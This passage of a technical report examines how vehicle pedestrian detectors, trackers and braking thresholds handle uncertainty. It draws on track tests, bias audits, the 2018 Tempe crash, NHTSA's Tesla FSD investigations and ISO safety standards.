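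or 0.013 percent. If the detector really misses this kind of person half the time, 0.05 becomes 0.5 and the correct figure is 11 percent. Both calculations assume independent frames. If the detector will either see this person in all three frames or in none, the three empty frames count as only one, and the probability is 34 percent.

The tracker's arithmetic is correct, but it overstates the odds that the road is clear by a factor of about 900. It also recovers slowly. Under its own assumptions, each new detection multiplies the odds that a pedestrian is present by 95, so it needs two detections to return to roughly even odds and a third to reach 99 percent.

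In *Vehicular Multi-Object Tracking with Persistent Detector Failures*, Motro and Ghosh (2019) give an example from real driving images in which a detector loses a distant car for three frames. A tracker that assumes the misses are independent lowers the car's probability of existence from 0.999 to 0.11. Their tracker, which allows for objects becoming temporarily undetectable, gives 0.875. Assuming independence can also lead a tracker to accept a vehicle that isn't there. In another example, a detector reported a bicycle, a signpost and some poles as a vehicle in four frames, with a confidence of only about 0.15 each time. In a simplified calculation, a tracker that treats the four detections as independent evidence assigns the vehicle a 0.998 probability of existence.

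Motro and Ghosh tested their changes on ten recorded drives with three sensor and detector combinations. Allowing for persistent phantoms raised a standard tracking score (maximum 100) by 5 to 14 points. Allowing for persistent misses raised it by at most 1.3 points. However, these drives contained few unexpected misses and the objects were vehicles, so the result does not show that persistent misses of unusual pedestrians are harmless.

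A gap in detection can delay braking even after the object reappears. In the highway runs of *Failure Analysis of Safety Controllers in Autonomous Vehicles Under Object-Based LiDAR Attacks* (2025), the vehicle ahead disappeared from the perception output for more than 0.4 seconds. When it reappeared, the controller treated it as a new object with no history. Braking began 0.6 seconds late on average, and 27.3 percent of the runs ended in a collision. Loss of an object's history also played a part in the fatal Tempe crash of 2018.

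### When a second sensor helps

A second sensor helps most if it fails for different reasons than the first. A carnival costume may keep a camera system from recognizing a pedestrian, but radar can still measure the distance to them. Radar doesn't help when a parked van hides a child, because the van blocks both sensors.

The benefit of a second sensor also depends on how the system combines the two. Suppose the camera and the radar each miss 10 percent of people and each report a phantom 1 percent of the time, with independent errors. If either sensor alone can trigger braking, the system misses 1 percent of people and has phantoms about 2 percent of the time. If both must agree, phantoms fall to 0.01 percent, but the system misses 19 percent of people. SMIRK requires both sensors to agree, so its radar protects against the camera's phantoms but can't make up for people the camera misses.

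Other systems combine probabilities. Starting from even odds and assuming independent sensors, they multiply the odds that each sensor gives:

$$\frac{p}{1-p} = \frac{p_{\text{cam}}}{1-p_{\text{cam}}} \times \frac{p_{\text{radar}}}{1-p_{\text{radar}}}.$$

If the radar puts the probability that a person is present at 0.9 and the camera puts it at 0.3, the combined probability is 0.79. If the camera mistakes the person for background and overconfidently puts the probability at 0.01, the combined probability is only 0.08, even with the same radar reading.

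Engineers can limit the camera's influence by setting a minimum score. If the system treats any camera score below 0.2 as 0.2, the result in the second case is 0.69. However, the camera can then no longer correct the radar when the radar is wrong, for example about a metal sign.

Adding a sensor can make a system worse. Motro and Ghosh added a sparse LiDAR with only six laser beams to a camera-based detector. The tracking score fell from 42.6 to 33.4, because the tracker often matched LiDAR readings from other objects to vehicles the camera had detected. Once the tracker kept a record of these false objects from frame to frame, the score rose to 46.5.

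### One second at 50 km/h

A car travelling at 50 km/h is 20 metres from a person standing in its path. If it brakes at 8 m/s² immediately, it stops in

$$\frac{v^2}{2a} = \frac{13.9^2}{2 \times 8} = 12 \text{ metres}.$$

If the car starts braking one second later, it has already covered 13.9 metres and has only 6.1 metres left, so it hits the person at about 35 km/h. The calculation assumes a dry road and brakes that reach full force at once, so a real car would hit the person somewhat faster.

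A short delay does no harm here, but a slightly longer one causes a collision. With a delay of 0.5 seconds, the car stops 1 metre short of the person. At 0.6 seconds, the average delay in the highway runs with the vanishing vehicle, the car hits the person at 9 km/h, and at 0.8 seconds it does so at 26 km/h. A tracker that runs at ten frames a second and waits for a third detection adds 0.2 seconds after the first. The car can still stop in time if the detector finds the person in consecutive frames, but not if it misses several in between.

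The car can start braking while it waits. If it brakes at 4 m/s² during the one-second delay and at 8 m/s² afterwards, it stops after 18 metres, 2 metres before the person. If the detection is false, the car has slowed needlessly by 14 km/h.

*Multi-level decision framework collision avoidance algorithm in emergency scenarios* (2023) uses two such stages but chooses between them by distance rather than certainty. In one simulation, the car detects a crossing pedestrian at 55 metres, which is less than the 67.6 metres at which it starts to brake but more than the 41.1-metre minimum it needs to stop at full force. It brakes at 4 m/s² until the remaining distance equals the minimum, then at 7 m/s², and stops in time.

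### Why hard braking needs more certainty than a warning

A needless warning annoys the driver, but needless emergency braking can cause a rear-end collision. Tesla drivers have complained about braking for no visible reason. According to *Vision Zero* (2019), designers therefore tune automatic emergency braking for extremely few false alarms and accept more misses. *Vision Zero* argues that a system which brakes earlier and more gently can accept more false alarms, because the deceleration builds up slowly enough not to surprise the driver behind.

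Railway engineers make the same distinction. *Mainline Automatic Train Horn and Brake Performance Metric* (2023) cites a proposal that an automatic train should make at most one needless emergency stop in 10,000 hours. It describes a much looser limit as acceptable for the warning horn, which doesn't block the line, although people living beside the track would object if it sounded constantly.

The rule Taylor and colleagues use for keeping boxes can also apply to actions. If preventing one collision is worth $\lambda$ needless actions, the car should act when the probability of a person reaches $1/(1+\lambda)$. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose one collision is as bad as 20 needless emergency stops. If nobody else would brake, $\lambda$ is 20 and the car should brake at a probability of 0.048. But if an attentive driver would prevent nine out of ten of these collisions anyway,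 the system's braking is worth a tenth as much, so $\lambda$ is 2 and the threshold rises to 0.33. For the same driver, suppose a needless warning is a twentieth as bad as a needless stop and a warning prevents half as many collisions as braking does. Then $\lambda$ for the warning is 20, and its threshold is 0.048.

A high braking threshold is justified partly because the driver may prevent the collision. If the driver is distracted and prevents only half of the collisions, the threshold should fall from 0.33 to 0.09. The thresholds also work only if the system's probabilities match how often its detections are correct. If the system gives unfamiliar people a probability of 0.2 when half of these detections are correct, a car with a braking threshold of 0.33 will warn the driver but won't brake, although it should do both.

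*Corridor-Based Monitoring and Emergency Braking Decision for Automated Vehicle Safety* (2026) describes a cautious backup brake that generally waits for several urgent sensor scans in a row before it acts. In simulated trials with crossing traffic, it braked in 26,276 of the 34,663 collisions that were avoidable, or 76 percent, and in 1.1 percent of the trials in which no braking was needed. A pedestrian just 0.4 metres wide counts as urgent only when the gap is already small. The paper justifies the missed collisions on the assumption that the main driving system will deal with most crossings first, but that assumption fails if the main system has confidently missed the person.

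### Passing uncertainty on to the planner

Instead of reducing a score to yes or no, a system can pass it on. Taş and Stiller propose a planner that calculates two plans together, one that ignores an uncertain object and one that treats it as real. Leaving out the corrections they make for the detector's error rates, the planner minimises

$$(1-p)\,J_{\text{ignore}} + p\,J_{\text{react}},$$

where $p$ is the probability that the object exists and each $J$ measures how uncomfortable a plan is. The two plans share their first moments, so a low $p$ produces a slight slowdown. A separate condition requires that the car can still stop before the object, whatever the value of $p$.

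That condition limits the damage from a wrong score. Suppose a car is travelling at 50 km/h and its detector gives a probability of 0.2 that there is a person 30 metres ahead. The car needs 12 metres to stop, so it has about 1.3 seconds before it must brake fully. According to Taş and Stiller, low-probability phantom detections often disappear in less than half a second. The car still brakes in time for a real person whose score stays too low, but not for one the detector misses entirely. The paper describes the method but doesn't measure how well it works.

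Shah, Ivanovic and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Class Uncertainty Propagation in Perception-Based Motion Planning*, did measure a planner that uses uncertainty. For every other vehicle, their planner receives a predicted position $\mu$ and a covariance matrix $\Sigma$ that describes the uncertainty of that prediction. It keeps the car out of the ellipse

$$(x-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1}(x-\mu) \le -2\ln(1-P),$$

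enlarged by the size of the vehicles, where $P$ is the required probability of avoiding a collision. For a $P$ of 0.95, the ellipse extends 2.45 standard deviations in every direction. With a standard deviation of 0.4 metres that is about 1 metre, and if the predictor overstates the covariance fourfold, it is 2 metres. On a narrow street, the extra metre can be the difference between passing a parked car and stopping behind it.

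The prediction networks HAICU and Trajectron++ differ mainly in that only HAICU can take in how sure the perception system is of each object's class. In simulated traffic, with plans reaching 8 seconds ahead, the overall driving score was 0.79 with HAICU, 0.55 with Trajectron++, and 0.72 with a simple rule that every vehicle keeps its current speed and direction.

With 3-second plans, HAICU again scored higher than Trajectron++, at 0.72 against 0.64. But the car using HAICU covered only 73 percent of the distance a human driver covered, compared with 85 percent for Trajectron++. The margins of error are wide enough that this difference could be due to chance.

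Better uncertainty estimates probably do not explain the gain. The simulation supplied no class probabilities for HAICU to pass on during the test, and both networks had a calibration error of 0.13 at 8 seconds on the same data. Shah and colleagues attribute the gain to HAICU's narrower predictions, which gave the true paths a higher probability.

Their second experiment tests the effect of uncertainty more directly, because it changes only the size of the covariance. Shrinking HAICU's covariance to a third raised the driving score from 0.73 to 0.77, and enlarging it fivefold lowered the score to 0.64. Shrinking it to a quarter let the car make more progress, but reduced the average time to collision from 3.2 to 2.3 seconds. The car therefore drives with needless caution when uncertainty is overstated and with a smaller safety margin when it is understated. The study didn't count needless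 braking separately.

*Not All Uncertainty Matters* (2026) argues that the size of an uncertainty is a poor guide to how cautious a car should be, and that the system should check whether resolving the uncertainty would change its plan. A vague shape behind a fence may not be worth checking again, but a shape in the lane is, even if the system is only slightly uncertain about it.

*Check Your Blind Spots* (2026) applies a similar idea by rechecking the parts of an image where an object would change the vehicle's plan. In one example, the first pass misses a car parked partly in the lane with a person at its open boot. The second pass detects the car, and the vehicle slows down. In another, the first pass draws one oversized box around several distant vehicles, and the vehicle brakes hard. The second pass replaces the box with separate ones, and the braking stops. The method can check places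 where the detector reported nothing, but it still relies on a detector to recognise what is there.

### Driving networks without a pedestrian score

Some newer systems use one large end-to-end network that turns camera images directly into a planned path. The network may still detect objects as an intermediate step, but no single pedestrian score determines whether the car brakes, so engineers have no threshold to adjust.

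In *Collision Risk Estimation via Loss Prediction in End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, Xiong, Liu and colleagues (2025) attached a small second network to four planners of this kind to estimate, from each planner's internal values, whether its planned path will end in a collision. They tested it with one planner, UniAD, in simulated dangerous situations and made the car brake to a standstill when the estimated risk was high. Collisions fell from 63.9 to 23.7 percent of runs. A simple rule that checked whether UniAD's own predictions of other road users overlapped its planned path reduced them to 33.3 percent, achieving about three quarters of the improvement without a learned monitor. Disagreement between repeated runs with dropout predicted collisions no better than guessing.

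Every situation in the simulator was dangerous, so this test couldn't measure how often the car would brake needlessly. In recordings of ordinary driving, with one false alarm every two minutes, the monitor detected 34 to 54 percent of the episodes in which a planned path led to a collision. To detect 71 to 84 percent, it had to raise a false alarm every 30 seconds, which would be too often for drivers to tolerate if each alarm made the car brake hard.

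The monitor also depends partly on what the planner has detected. Between 11 and 21 percent of the collisions in these recordings involved an object that the planner hadn't detected. A simpler version of the monitor, which uses only the internal values, caught some of these collisions, but fewer than it caught when the planner had detected the object.

### The driver as the last fallback

When the system fails, the driver has to brake. In the example with the person 20 metres ahead, the car reaches them in 1.4 seconds. If an attentive driver needs 1.5 seconds to respond to a warning, one given at that moment comes too late to lower the impact speed.

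Drivers who have handed over the driving can take much longer to respond. In *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, Eriksson and Stanton (2017) asked 26 people in a driving simulator to take back control when nothing urgent was happening, which took them between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds. Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019) compared 129 studies in *Determinants of Take-Over Time from Automated Driving* and found that drivers respond faster in urgent situations and more slowly when they are holding a device or looking away from the road. Such experiments usually include a request to take over. If the detector has missed a pedestrian, the car makes no request, and the driver has to notice the danger unprompted.

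Watching the road doesn't guarantee a response either. In *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (2018), Victor, Tivesten and colleagues let 76 people use a very reliable driving system on a test track, then put an object in the lane that the car would not avoid. Twenty-one of them crashed while looking at it, although some had received reminders to supervise or explanations of the system's limits. They had apparently come to expect the car to avoid it. This is a problem for any design that relies on an attentive driver to justify a high braking threshold, since a system that nearly always works may make the driver less likely to step in.

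An earlier warning would help, but the car would have to give it from further away. At 50 km/h, a driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react needs the warning at least 33 metres before the person to stop in time, and one who takes 3 seconds needs it at least 54 metres before. The person who was about 190 pixels high at 22 metres in Feifel and colleagues' images would be only about 77 pixels high at 54 metres. The detector would have to recognise the person from far less detail, and the system would often have to warn the driver on a lower score.

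## What do track tests, detector audits and crash investigations show?

Carmakers rarely let outsiders examine the detectors in their production cars, so most public evidence comes from how the cars behave on test tracks or in crashes. A track test shows whether a car brakes for a person, but not what confidence score the detector gave. A crash investigation can reveal much more if investigators get the car's internal records.

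### Reflective clothing on the test track

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research body funded by car insurers, has found that pedestrian AEB barely reduces crashes on dark roads. Kidd and Spivey (2024), in *A case study of nighttime pedestrian automatic emergency braking performance*, tested whether brighter clothing or better street lighting would help. They used a 2023 Honda CR-V, Mazda CX-5 and Subaru Forester. Each car approached at 40 km/h while an adult-sized dummy crossed the road in front of it.

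The dummy wore black, white, a reflective jacket over black trousers, or black clothes with reflective strips on the limbs and joints. Light towers lit the crossing at 0, 10 or 20 lux, and 20 lux is the level that US federal guidance recommends. IIHS's *High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors* (2025) gives the average speed reduction for each combination. The results with low-beam headlights were:

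| Car | Light on the crossing | Black | White | Reflective jacket | Reflective strips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honda CR-V | None | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Honda CR-V | 10 lux | 9% | 95% | 0% | 0% |
| Honda CR-V | 20 lux | 39% | 62% | 0% | 0% |
| Mazda CX-5 | None | 30% | 38% | 53% | 0% |
| Mazda CX-5 | 10 lux | 31% | 33% | 58% | 0% |
| Mazda CX-5 | 20 lux | 84% | 32% | 62% | 0% |
| Subaru Forester | None | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
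| Subaru Forester | 10 lux | 100% | 100% | 100% | 82% |
| Subaru Forester | 20 lux | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The CR-V hit the dummy in 84 percent of all trials, the CX-5 in 88 percent and the Forester in 2 percent (one trial). When the dummy wore black on an unlit road, high beams helped the CR-V slow by 40 percent and the CX-5 by 68 percent.

The reflective strips gave the clearest result, as neither the CR-V nor the CX-5 slowed for them in any lighting. Road workers wear similar strips because the pattern of moving joints lets drivers recognise a walking person quickly.

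The strips and the jacket reflect more of the headlights' light back towards the car than black cloth does, so a shortage of light can't explain why the two systems struggled. Kidd and Spivey suggest that the hardware may be insufficient, or the detection algorithms too brittle to cope with varied appearances at night. If the hardware is at fault, the strips might be so bright that they wash out the camera image around them. If the algorithms are at fault, the image might be good, but a set of bright moving bars might look too little like the pedestrians in the training data. The test recorded only how much each car slowed, so its results don't show which explanation is right, and IIHS says it doesn't know the cause.

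Some of the smaller differences may be due to chance. The Forester's one collision made up 2 percent of its trials, which implies 40 to 66 trials, or about four for each of the 13 combinations of clothing and light. With so few trials, the CR-V's better result for white clothing at 10 lux than at 20 is weak evidence of a real difference. Chance is a much less likely explanation for the CR-V's failure to brake at all in six combinations of reflective clothing and lighting.

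The CR-V had also earned an "advanced" rating in IIHS's earlier night-time evaluation, in which the dummies wear black shirts and blue trousers. A good result with one outfit was evidently a poor guide to results with others. But the Forester stopped for nearly everything, so at least one 2023 production car could do the task. Three models from one year can't show how common the problem is, and NHTSA has since run low-light tests on 2025 models.

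### Audits by age, skin tone and wheelchair use

Testers can easily change a dummy's clothing. To study differences between groups of real people, researchers usually run detectors on street images that annotators have labeled with each pedestrian's apparent age or skin tone, then compare how often the detectors miss each group.

Li, Chen and colleagues (2024) tested eight research detectors in *Bias Behind the Wheel*. The miss rate was about 20 percentage points higher for children than for adults. Part of that gap may be due to size rather than unfamiliarity, because a child covers fewer pixels than an adult at the same distance. The danger is the same either way, but the remedy depends on the cause. More training images of children would help if the detector had seen too few of them, whereas too few pixels would require a higher-resolution camera.

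*Predictive Inequity in Object Detection* (Wilson, Hoffman and Morgenstern, 2019) compared detectors' accuracy on pedestrians with lighter and darker skin, using pedestrians from BDD100K. The detectors were about five percentage points less accurate on average for people with darker skin. Neither time of day nor occlusion by other objects accounted for the difference.

The evidence about wheelchair users is thinner. Jutta Treviranus, a Canadian researcher in inclusive design, has described testing models for guiding automated vehicles at intersections. When she tested them with a friend who pushes her wheelchair backwards with her feet, the models' output was to drive on. After the developers added more wheelchair users to the training data, the models made the same mistake with greater confidence. Treviranus presumed that they had learned from typical wheelchair users which way a wheelchair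 moves. This is one person's account without published figures, but it plausibly illustrates how more data can make a detector more confident without making it correct about an unusual case.

None of these tests used a production driver assistance system. The two image audits used research detectors, mostly trained on public datasets, while carmakers train on much larger private collections. The audits therefore show that ordinary training can produce such gaps, but not whether any car on sale has them. A track test with child-sized dummies, or with dummies in wheelchairs, would check that more directly.

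### Tempe: a pedestrian with no history

The best-documented failure of this kind involved an automated test vehicle, not a consumer car with driver assistance. In March 2018, a Volvo XC90 carrying Uber's experimental driving system killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) published its findings in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). Herzberg, 49, was walking a bicycle across the road at 9:58 p.m., according to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*.

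The self-driving Uber SUV's sensors detected the pedestrian in time. WNYC's *Feds Say Self-Driving Uber SUV Did Not Recognize Jaywalking Pedestrian* (2019) reports that the system combined radar, LiDAR and a camera, and detected her 5.6 seconds before impact. But it recognised the emergency only 1.2 seconds before impact, according to Smart Cities Dive. In the 4.4 seconds between, it kept reclassifying her. Streetsblog (2019) lists the labels as vehicle, bicycle and unknown object.

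Those changes of class mattered because the system predicted an object's movement from its class and its earlier positions. It predicted that a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane would continue along that lane, and it treated an unknown object as stationary. Whenever the class changed, the system stopped using the positions recorded under the old class. A person walking at 1.4 metres a second covers about 6 metres, or nearly two lanes, in 4.4 seconds, but the system kept discarding the evidence of that movement. The NTSB concluded that it was "unable to correctly predict the path of the detected object". The design also did not account for people crossing outside a crosswalk.

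Uber had also programmed the system to wait one second before responding to a recognised hazard, to avoid braking for false alarms. This used up nearly all of the remaining 1.2 seconds. Uber had not designed the system to brake at full force if that could no longer prevent the collision. Fortune (2019) reports that the operator, who was supposed to step in, was watching a video on a mobile device.

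Even perfectly calibrated confidence scores would have helped only indirectly, because the system discarded Herzberg's earlier positions each time it changed her label. A tracker that kept an object's position and speed regardless of its label would have shown something moving steadily into the car's path, and the car could have braked for it without identifying it.

Uber told the NTSB that its revised software would have identified Herzberg correctly and begun controlled braking more than 4 seconds before the original impact. This is the company's claim about a crash it had already studied in detail, so it is weak evidence of how the new software would respond to other unusual pedestrians.

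The NTSB also attributed the crash partly to Uber's inadequate assessment of safety risks, poor supervision of its operators and failure to do enough about their complacency. One crash can't show how often such failures happen, but investigators could trace this one from the first detection to the impact, which public evidence rarely allows for consumer cars.

### Tesla's Full Self-Driving in glare, fog and dust

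Despite its name, Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, is only a Level 2 system. On 17 October 2024, NHTSA opened an investigation of FSD, PE24031, covering about 2.4 million vehicles. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024) cites four crashes in which a car using FSD had entered an area of sun glare, fog or airborne dust. In one, the car killed a pedestrian, and another involved a reported injury.

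NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, EA26002, on 18 March 2026. By then it had counted nine crashes, with one death and one injury. The analysis covers about 3.2 million vehicles.

NHTSA also changed its description of the suspected defect. In 2024, it was asking whether FSD reacted appropriately to poor visibility. *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), the NHTSA document that closed the first stage of the investigation, describes a different problem: the car may fail to detect its own degraded state and warn the driver.

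FSD relies entirely on cameras. When Tesla began to drop radar in mid-2021, it developed a degradation detection system to detect poor camera visibility, and installed it through a software update. In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, this system failed to detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. An alert that late is of little use, because even an attentive driver at 50 km/h needs more than 30 metres of warning.

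NHTSA learned of further crashes in similar conditions from Tesla's answers. In each, FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. NHTSA doesn't state in its summaries whether FSD had detected the pedestrian who died.

The fatal crash happened on 28 November 2023, and Tesla reported it to NHTSA on 27 June 2024. The next day, Tesla began developing an update to the degradation detection system. By Tesla's analysis, the update "may have affected" three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it at the time, but Tesla did not claim it would have prevented them. NHTSA didn't know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had received it.

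In the document that opened the engineering analysis, NHTSA extends its concern to the system "both as originally deployed and later updated" and adds six recent incidents that may be related.

NHTSA believes that these crashes may have been under-reported, because Tesla told the agency that limitations in its data and labelling prevented it from identifying them consistently. Even a complete count wouldn't give a crash rate, which also requires the distance driven with FSD in poor visibility. NHTSA has asked for Tesla's monthly mileage in each driving mode, but those figures cover all weather conditions.

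### Tesla's position and the state of the case

Tesla has defended the technology mainly in public statements. On an April 2025 earnings call, it said it had made a breakthrough, called direct photon counting, that eliminates the degradation glare causes in its cameras. NHTSA has asked for a technical description, test results and a list of the cars that have it.

Tesla's website states in a footnote that FSD requires active supervision and doesn't make the car autonomous, but its social media posts make much bolder claims. NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter of 2 July to Tesla, quotes the company as writing that FSD "can drive in whiteout conditions" and its chief executive, Elon Musk, that it "can operate in all conditions". NHTSA lists 15 such examples and asks whether each is accurate and whether it implies more capability than the system has. This is directly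 relevant to the crashes because NHTSA suspects that the drivers may not have known that conditions had exceeded what FSD could handle, or that they had to intervene.

Tesla had until 12 August to answer the letter's 24 requests. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) moved the deadline for eight of them to 23 September. Those eight include requests for details of each crash, the design of driver alerts and changes meant to reduce false braking. No recall, closure of the investigation or published reply from Tesla had emerged by early October 2026.

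Electrek's *Tesla is one step away from having to recall FSD* says an engineering analysis usually takes up to 18 months, so this one would end by about September 2027. NHTSA then either closes the case or presses for a recall. The headline is therefore premature, because the evidence so far supports a serious suspicion but not a finding of a defect.

### The threshold behind a warning

In its letter, NHTSA asks Tesla for the confidence threshold that triggers each alert FSD can show the driver. It also asks about two components that Tesla calls the Legacy Vision Failsafe and the Vision Failsafe Ranker. For each component, Tesla must state how many training, validation and test examples it used, and how many of them show fog, glare or airborne dust.

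Tesla also has to supply each component's counts of correct alarms, false alarms, correct silences and misses. These figures would show how many misses Tesla accepts to keep false alarms down.

In the letter, NHTSA also asks how long FSD takes to recognise that its view is obscured, how long it then takes to alert the driver, and how long the driver has between the alert and FSD switching off. A failsafe that detects every case of glare could still be dangerous if it took several seconds to detect the glare and alert the driver.

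Drivers can also miss an alert that arrives in time. In 2024, Tesla changed the colour of its "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed the chime. A driver looking out of the side window can't see the message, but could have heard the chime. NHTSA has asked Tesla for its reasons and for any tests of the effect on drivers. Tesla's reasons aren't public, but it may have wanted to spare drivers a frequent and usually needless noise.

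NHTSA also asks for everything connected with an internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us", which it considers particularly relevant to what Tesla understood about the limits of a camera-only system. NHTSA doesn't disclose the document's contents in the letter.

### Needless braking

Tesla's cars have also drawn the opposite complaint, that they brake for no apparent reason. NHTSA had 354 such complaints when it opened its inquiry PE22002 in February 2022. NHTSA's *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2022) put the number of cars covered by the inquiry at 416,000, which had grown to 695,000 by the time NHTSA closed it on 29 June 2026. By then, NHTSA and Tesla had received reports about some 25,900 of those cars, or 3.7 percent.

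The reports concerned adaptive cruise control, Autopilot and FSD, not AEB. According to NHTSA's *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026), a car typically lost 10 to 20 mph within one to three seconds at highway speed, with nothing ahead in its lane. The deceleration could therefore range from 1.5 m/s² (10 mph in three seconds), which is fairly gentle, to 8.9 m/s² (20 mph in one second), which is effectively an emergency stop. Many drivers described sunny roads with shadows on them. Some of the behaviour in Tesla's data coincided with the switch from radar and cameras to cameras alone.

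NHTSA found no crashes. Drivers usually overrode the braking with the accelerator, and the cars stayed in their lanes. Tesla released two software updates in early 2022 that targeted the problem, and reports later fell to 45 in 2024, 19 in 2025 and three in the first half of 2026. NHTSA closed the case because the demonstrated hazard was low, but said the closure was not a finding that no defect exists.

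Comparing 25,900 cars and no crashes with nine crashes and a death does not by itself show that Tesla should accept more needless braking in exchange for fewer misses, because the two sets of numbers come about in different ways. A driver notices every sudden slowdown and may complain about it. But when FSD fails to detect that glare has blinded its cameras, an attentive driver may simply brake and never learn that the system missed anything. Most such failures would leave no complaint, so investigators mainly see the ones that end in a crash.

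In its July 2026 letter, NHTSA connects the two cases by asking Tesla to list every change since April 2023 meant to reduce false braking in poor visibility, and to describe any trade-offs, including changes in the rate of misses. If Tesla made FSD less willing to brake for uncertain objects in glare, that could explain both fewer phantom stops and more missed vehicles. Nothing public shows that Tesla did this, but its answer to NHTSA could show whether it did.

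Needless braking may also be more dangerous than the closed inquiry suggests. TechRadar's *Tesla telemetry reportedly reveals that Autopilot was active during two fatal crashes* describes two cars that came to a complete stop on freeways before the impacts. The public crash data omit the narrative and the software version, so it's impossible to tell whether a phantom detection, a fault or something else stopped the cars.

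### Sensor, appearance or tracking?

A degraded sensor, an unfamiliar appearance and faulty tracking can each keep a car from braking, but they leave different traces in its records. If glare or dust has degraded the camera, the images are poor, and the detector should have trouble with ordinary cars and people too. If a person looks unfamiliar, the image is clear and the detector finds everything else, but it gives that person no bounding box or a low score. If the tracker is at fault, the boxes appear in frame after frame, but the system later loses the object or its history.

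The NTSB could identify the tracking fault in Tempe because it had the system's record of detections and labels. The IIHS test has no such record. An inexpensive first step would be to repeat the test with a separate camera behind the windscreen. Its pictures might show whether the reflective strips wash out the image, although the car's own camera could have different exposure settings.

In the Tesla investigation, NHTSA said that FSD "lost track of or never detected" the vehicle ahead, which covers at least two kinds of failure. Glare could cause either one, by hiding the vehicle from the start or by hiding it long enough for the tracker to drop it. But a tracker that drops vehicles too quickly would produce the same crash after only brief glare, and would need a different fix.

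The cause can be even less certain when a crash is recent. In October 2026, a Tesla drove through a closed section of freeway in Fairfield, California, and hit a parked patrol car, seriously injuring two officers. Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026) reports that the driver told investigators he had been asleep with FSD engaged, but they hadn't independently confirmed this. If FSD was driving, flares and flashing lights could have dazzled a camera, or the system could have mishandled an unusual scene, a closed freeway full of cones. Without the car's data, both explanations are guesses, and it is also uncertain whether FSD was driving.

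NHTSA has asked Tesla for the data that could settle such questions in the cases under investigation, including vehicle logs, annotated video and renderings of FSD's planned path. If Tesla requests confidential treatment for this material, the public would see only a redacted version.

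## What do safety standards expect of a system's judgement of its own reliability?

Suppose a car with pedestrian AEB is heading into a low sun, and someone is crouching in its lane to pick up a bag. The detector gives the person a score of 0.2, and the car doesn't brake. Three International Organization for Standardization (ISO) documents could apply to this miss, depending on its cause.

ISO 26262 applies if something was broken, for example, if a damaged memory chip corrupted the image or a programming error deleted the person's bounding box. *What to expect with version 3 of ISO 26262*, from the US safety-testing company UL, describes the standard as limited to malfunctions. If the camera and the software worked exactly as built, ISO 21448 applies instead. In its terms, the detector's inability to recognise crouching people is a functional insufficiency, and the low sun is a triggering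 condition, a circumstance that turns the insufficiency into hazardous behaviour. ISO/PAS 8800 extends both standards to components that use artificial intelligence, such as the detector.

A network that gives a misleading confidence score is usually computing correctly, so a search for malfunctions finds nothing. *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations* (Pavlitska et al., 2026) compares how standards cover five weaknesses of neural networks. Its table marks ISO 26262 as covering none of them. ISO 21448 and ISO/PAS 8800 both cover generalisation, which is how well a network copes with inputs it wasn't trained on.

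A system's assessment of its own reliability can fall under all three documents. A broken heater that lets the camera fog up is a fault, glare is a triggering condition, and a learned monitor that fails to detect the glare has an insufficiency. Simpler functions need fewer standards. *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025) applies only ISO 26262 and ISO/PAS 8800 to a network that estimates a battery's charge, because the system has no complex sensors.

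Carmakers follow these standards voluntarily unless a contract or a regulation obliges them to.

### ISO 21448 and the search for unknown hazards

ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), defines the safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF) as the absence of unreasonable risk from functional insufficiencies. The standard covers emergency intervention systems and automation Levels 1 to 5, so it applies to Level 2 features and to pedestrian AEB, which doesn't count as driving automation under SAE's definitions. It also covers foreseeable misuse, which would include a driver who stops watching the road.

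ISO publishes only the standard's scope and contents list for free, but the chapter headings show the order of the work. The developer first specifies what the function should do, then identifies hazards, such as not braking for a person in the lane, and sets acceptance criteria for the remaining risk. The developer then searches for insufficiencies and triggering conditions in the sensors, the planning software and the way drivers misuse the function. This search should identify the low sun and ideally the crouching person as triggering conditions.

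If the system doesn't respond acceptably, the developer can modify it, restrict its use, hand control to the driver, or address misuse. Modifying it by adding crouching people to the training data doesn't require the system to assess its own reliability. Switching a function off in glare or handing control to the driver works only if the car detects the glare, and NHTSA suspects that Tesla's FSD did not do this adequately.

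The developer then tests the system in known scenarios and looks for unknown ones. The standard divides scenarios into four areas, shown here with examples from the low-sun case:

| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| **Known** | Area 1: a person standing in daylight, whom the car detects in tests | Area 2: the crouching person in low sun, after a test has revealed the miss |
| **Unknown** | Area 4: a person kneeling at dusk, whom the car would detect but nobody has tested | Area 3: the crouching person in low sun, before anyone knows of the miss |

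Finding the miss moves it from Area 3 to Area 2, and a successful fix moves it to Area 1. A runtime monitor can help engineers find misses if it saves unfamiliar images for them to examine, but it won't save an unfamiliar image that it classifies as familiar.

Nobody can list the contents of Area 3, so a developer has to estimate its risk from how often surprises occur. If hazardous misses happen at random at an average rate of $r$ per kilometre, the probability of driving $d$ kilometres without one is $e^{-rd}$. If the acceptance criterion is one such miss in 10 million kilometres, a system exactly at that limit would have a 5 percent chance of showing none in about 30 million kilometres. A hundred test cars that each drive 50,000 kilometres a year would need six years to drive that far. The result would hold only for roads and people like those on the test routes, and a retrained detector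 may need a new test.

ISO's 2021 draft of the standard lists an annex with a worked example of an acceptable rate of needless AEB braking, but no such example for missed pedestrians. One likely reason is that needless braking is much easier to count, as in the Tesla inquiries.

### What ISO/PAS 8800 requires of the detector

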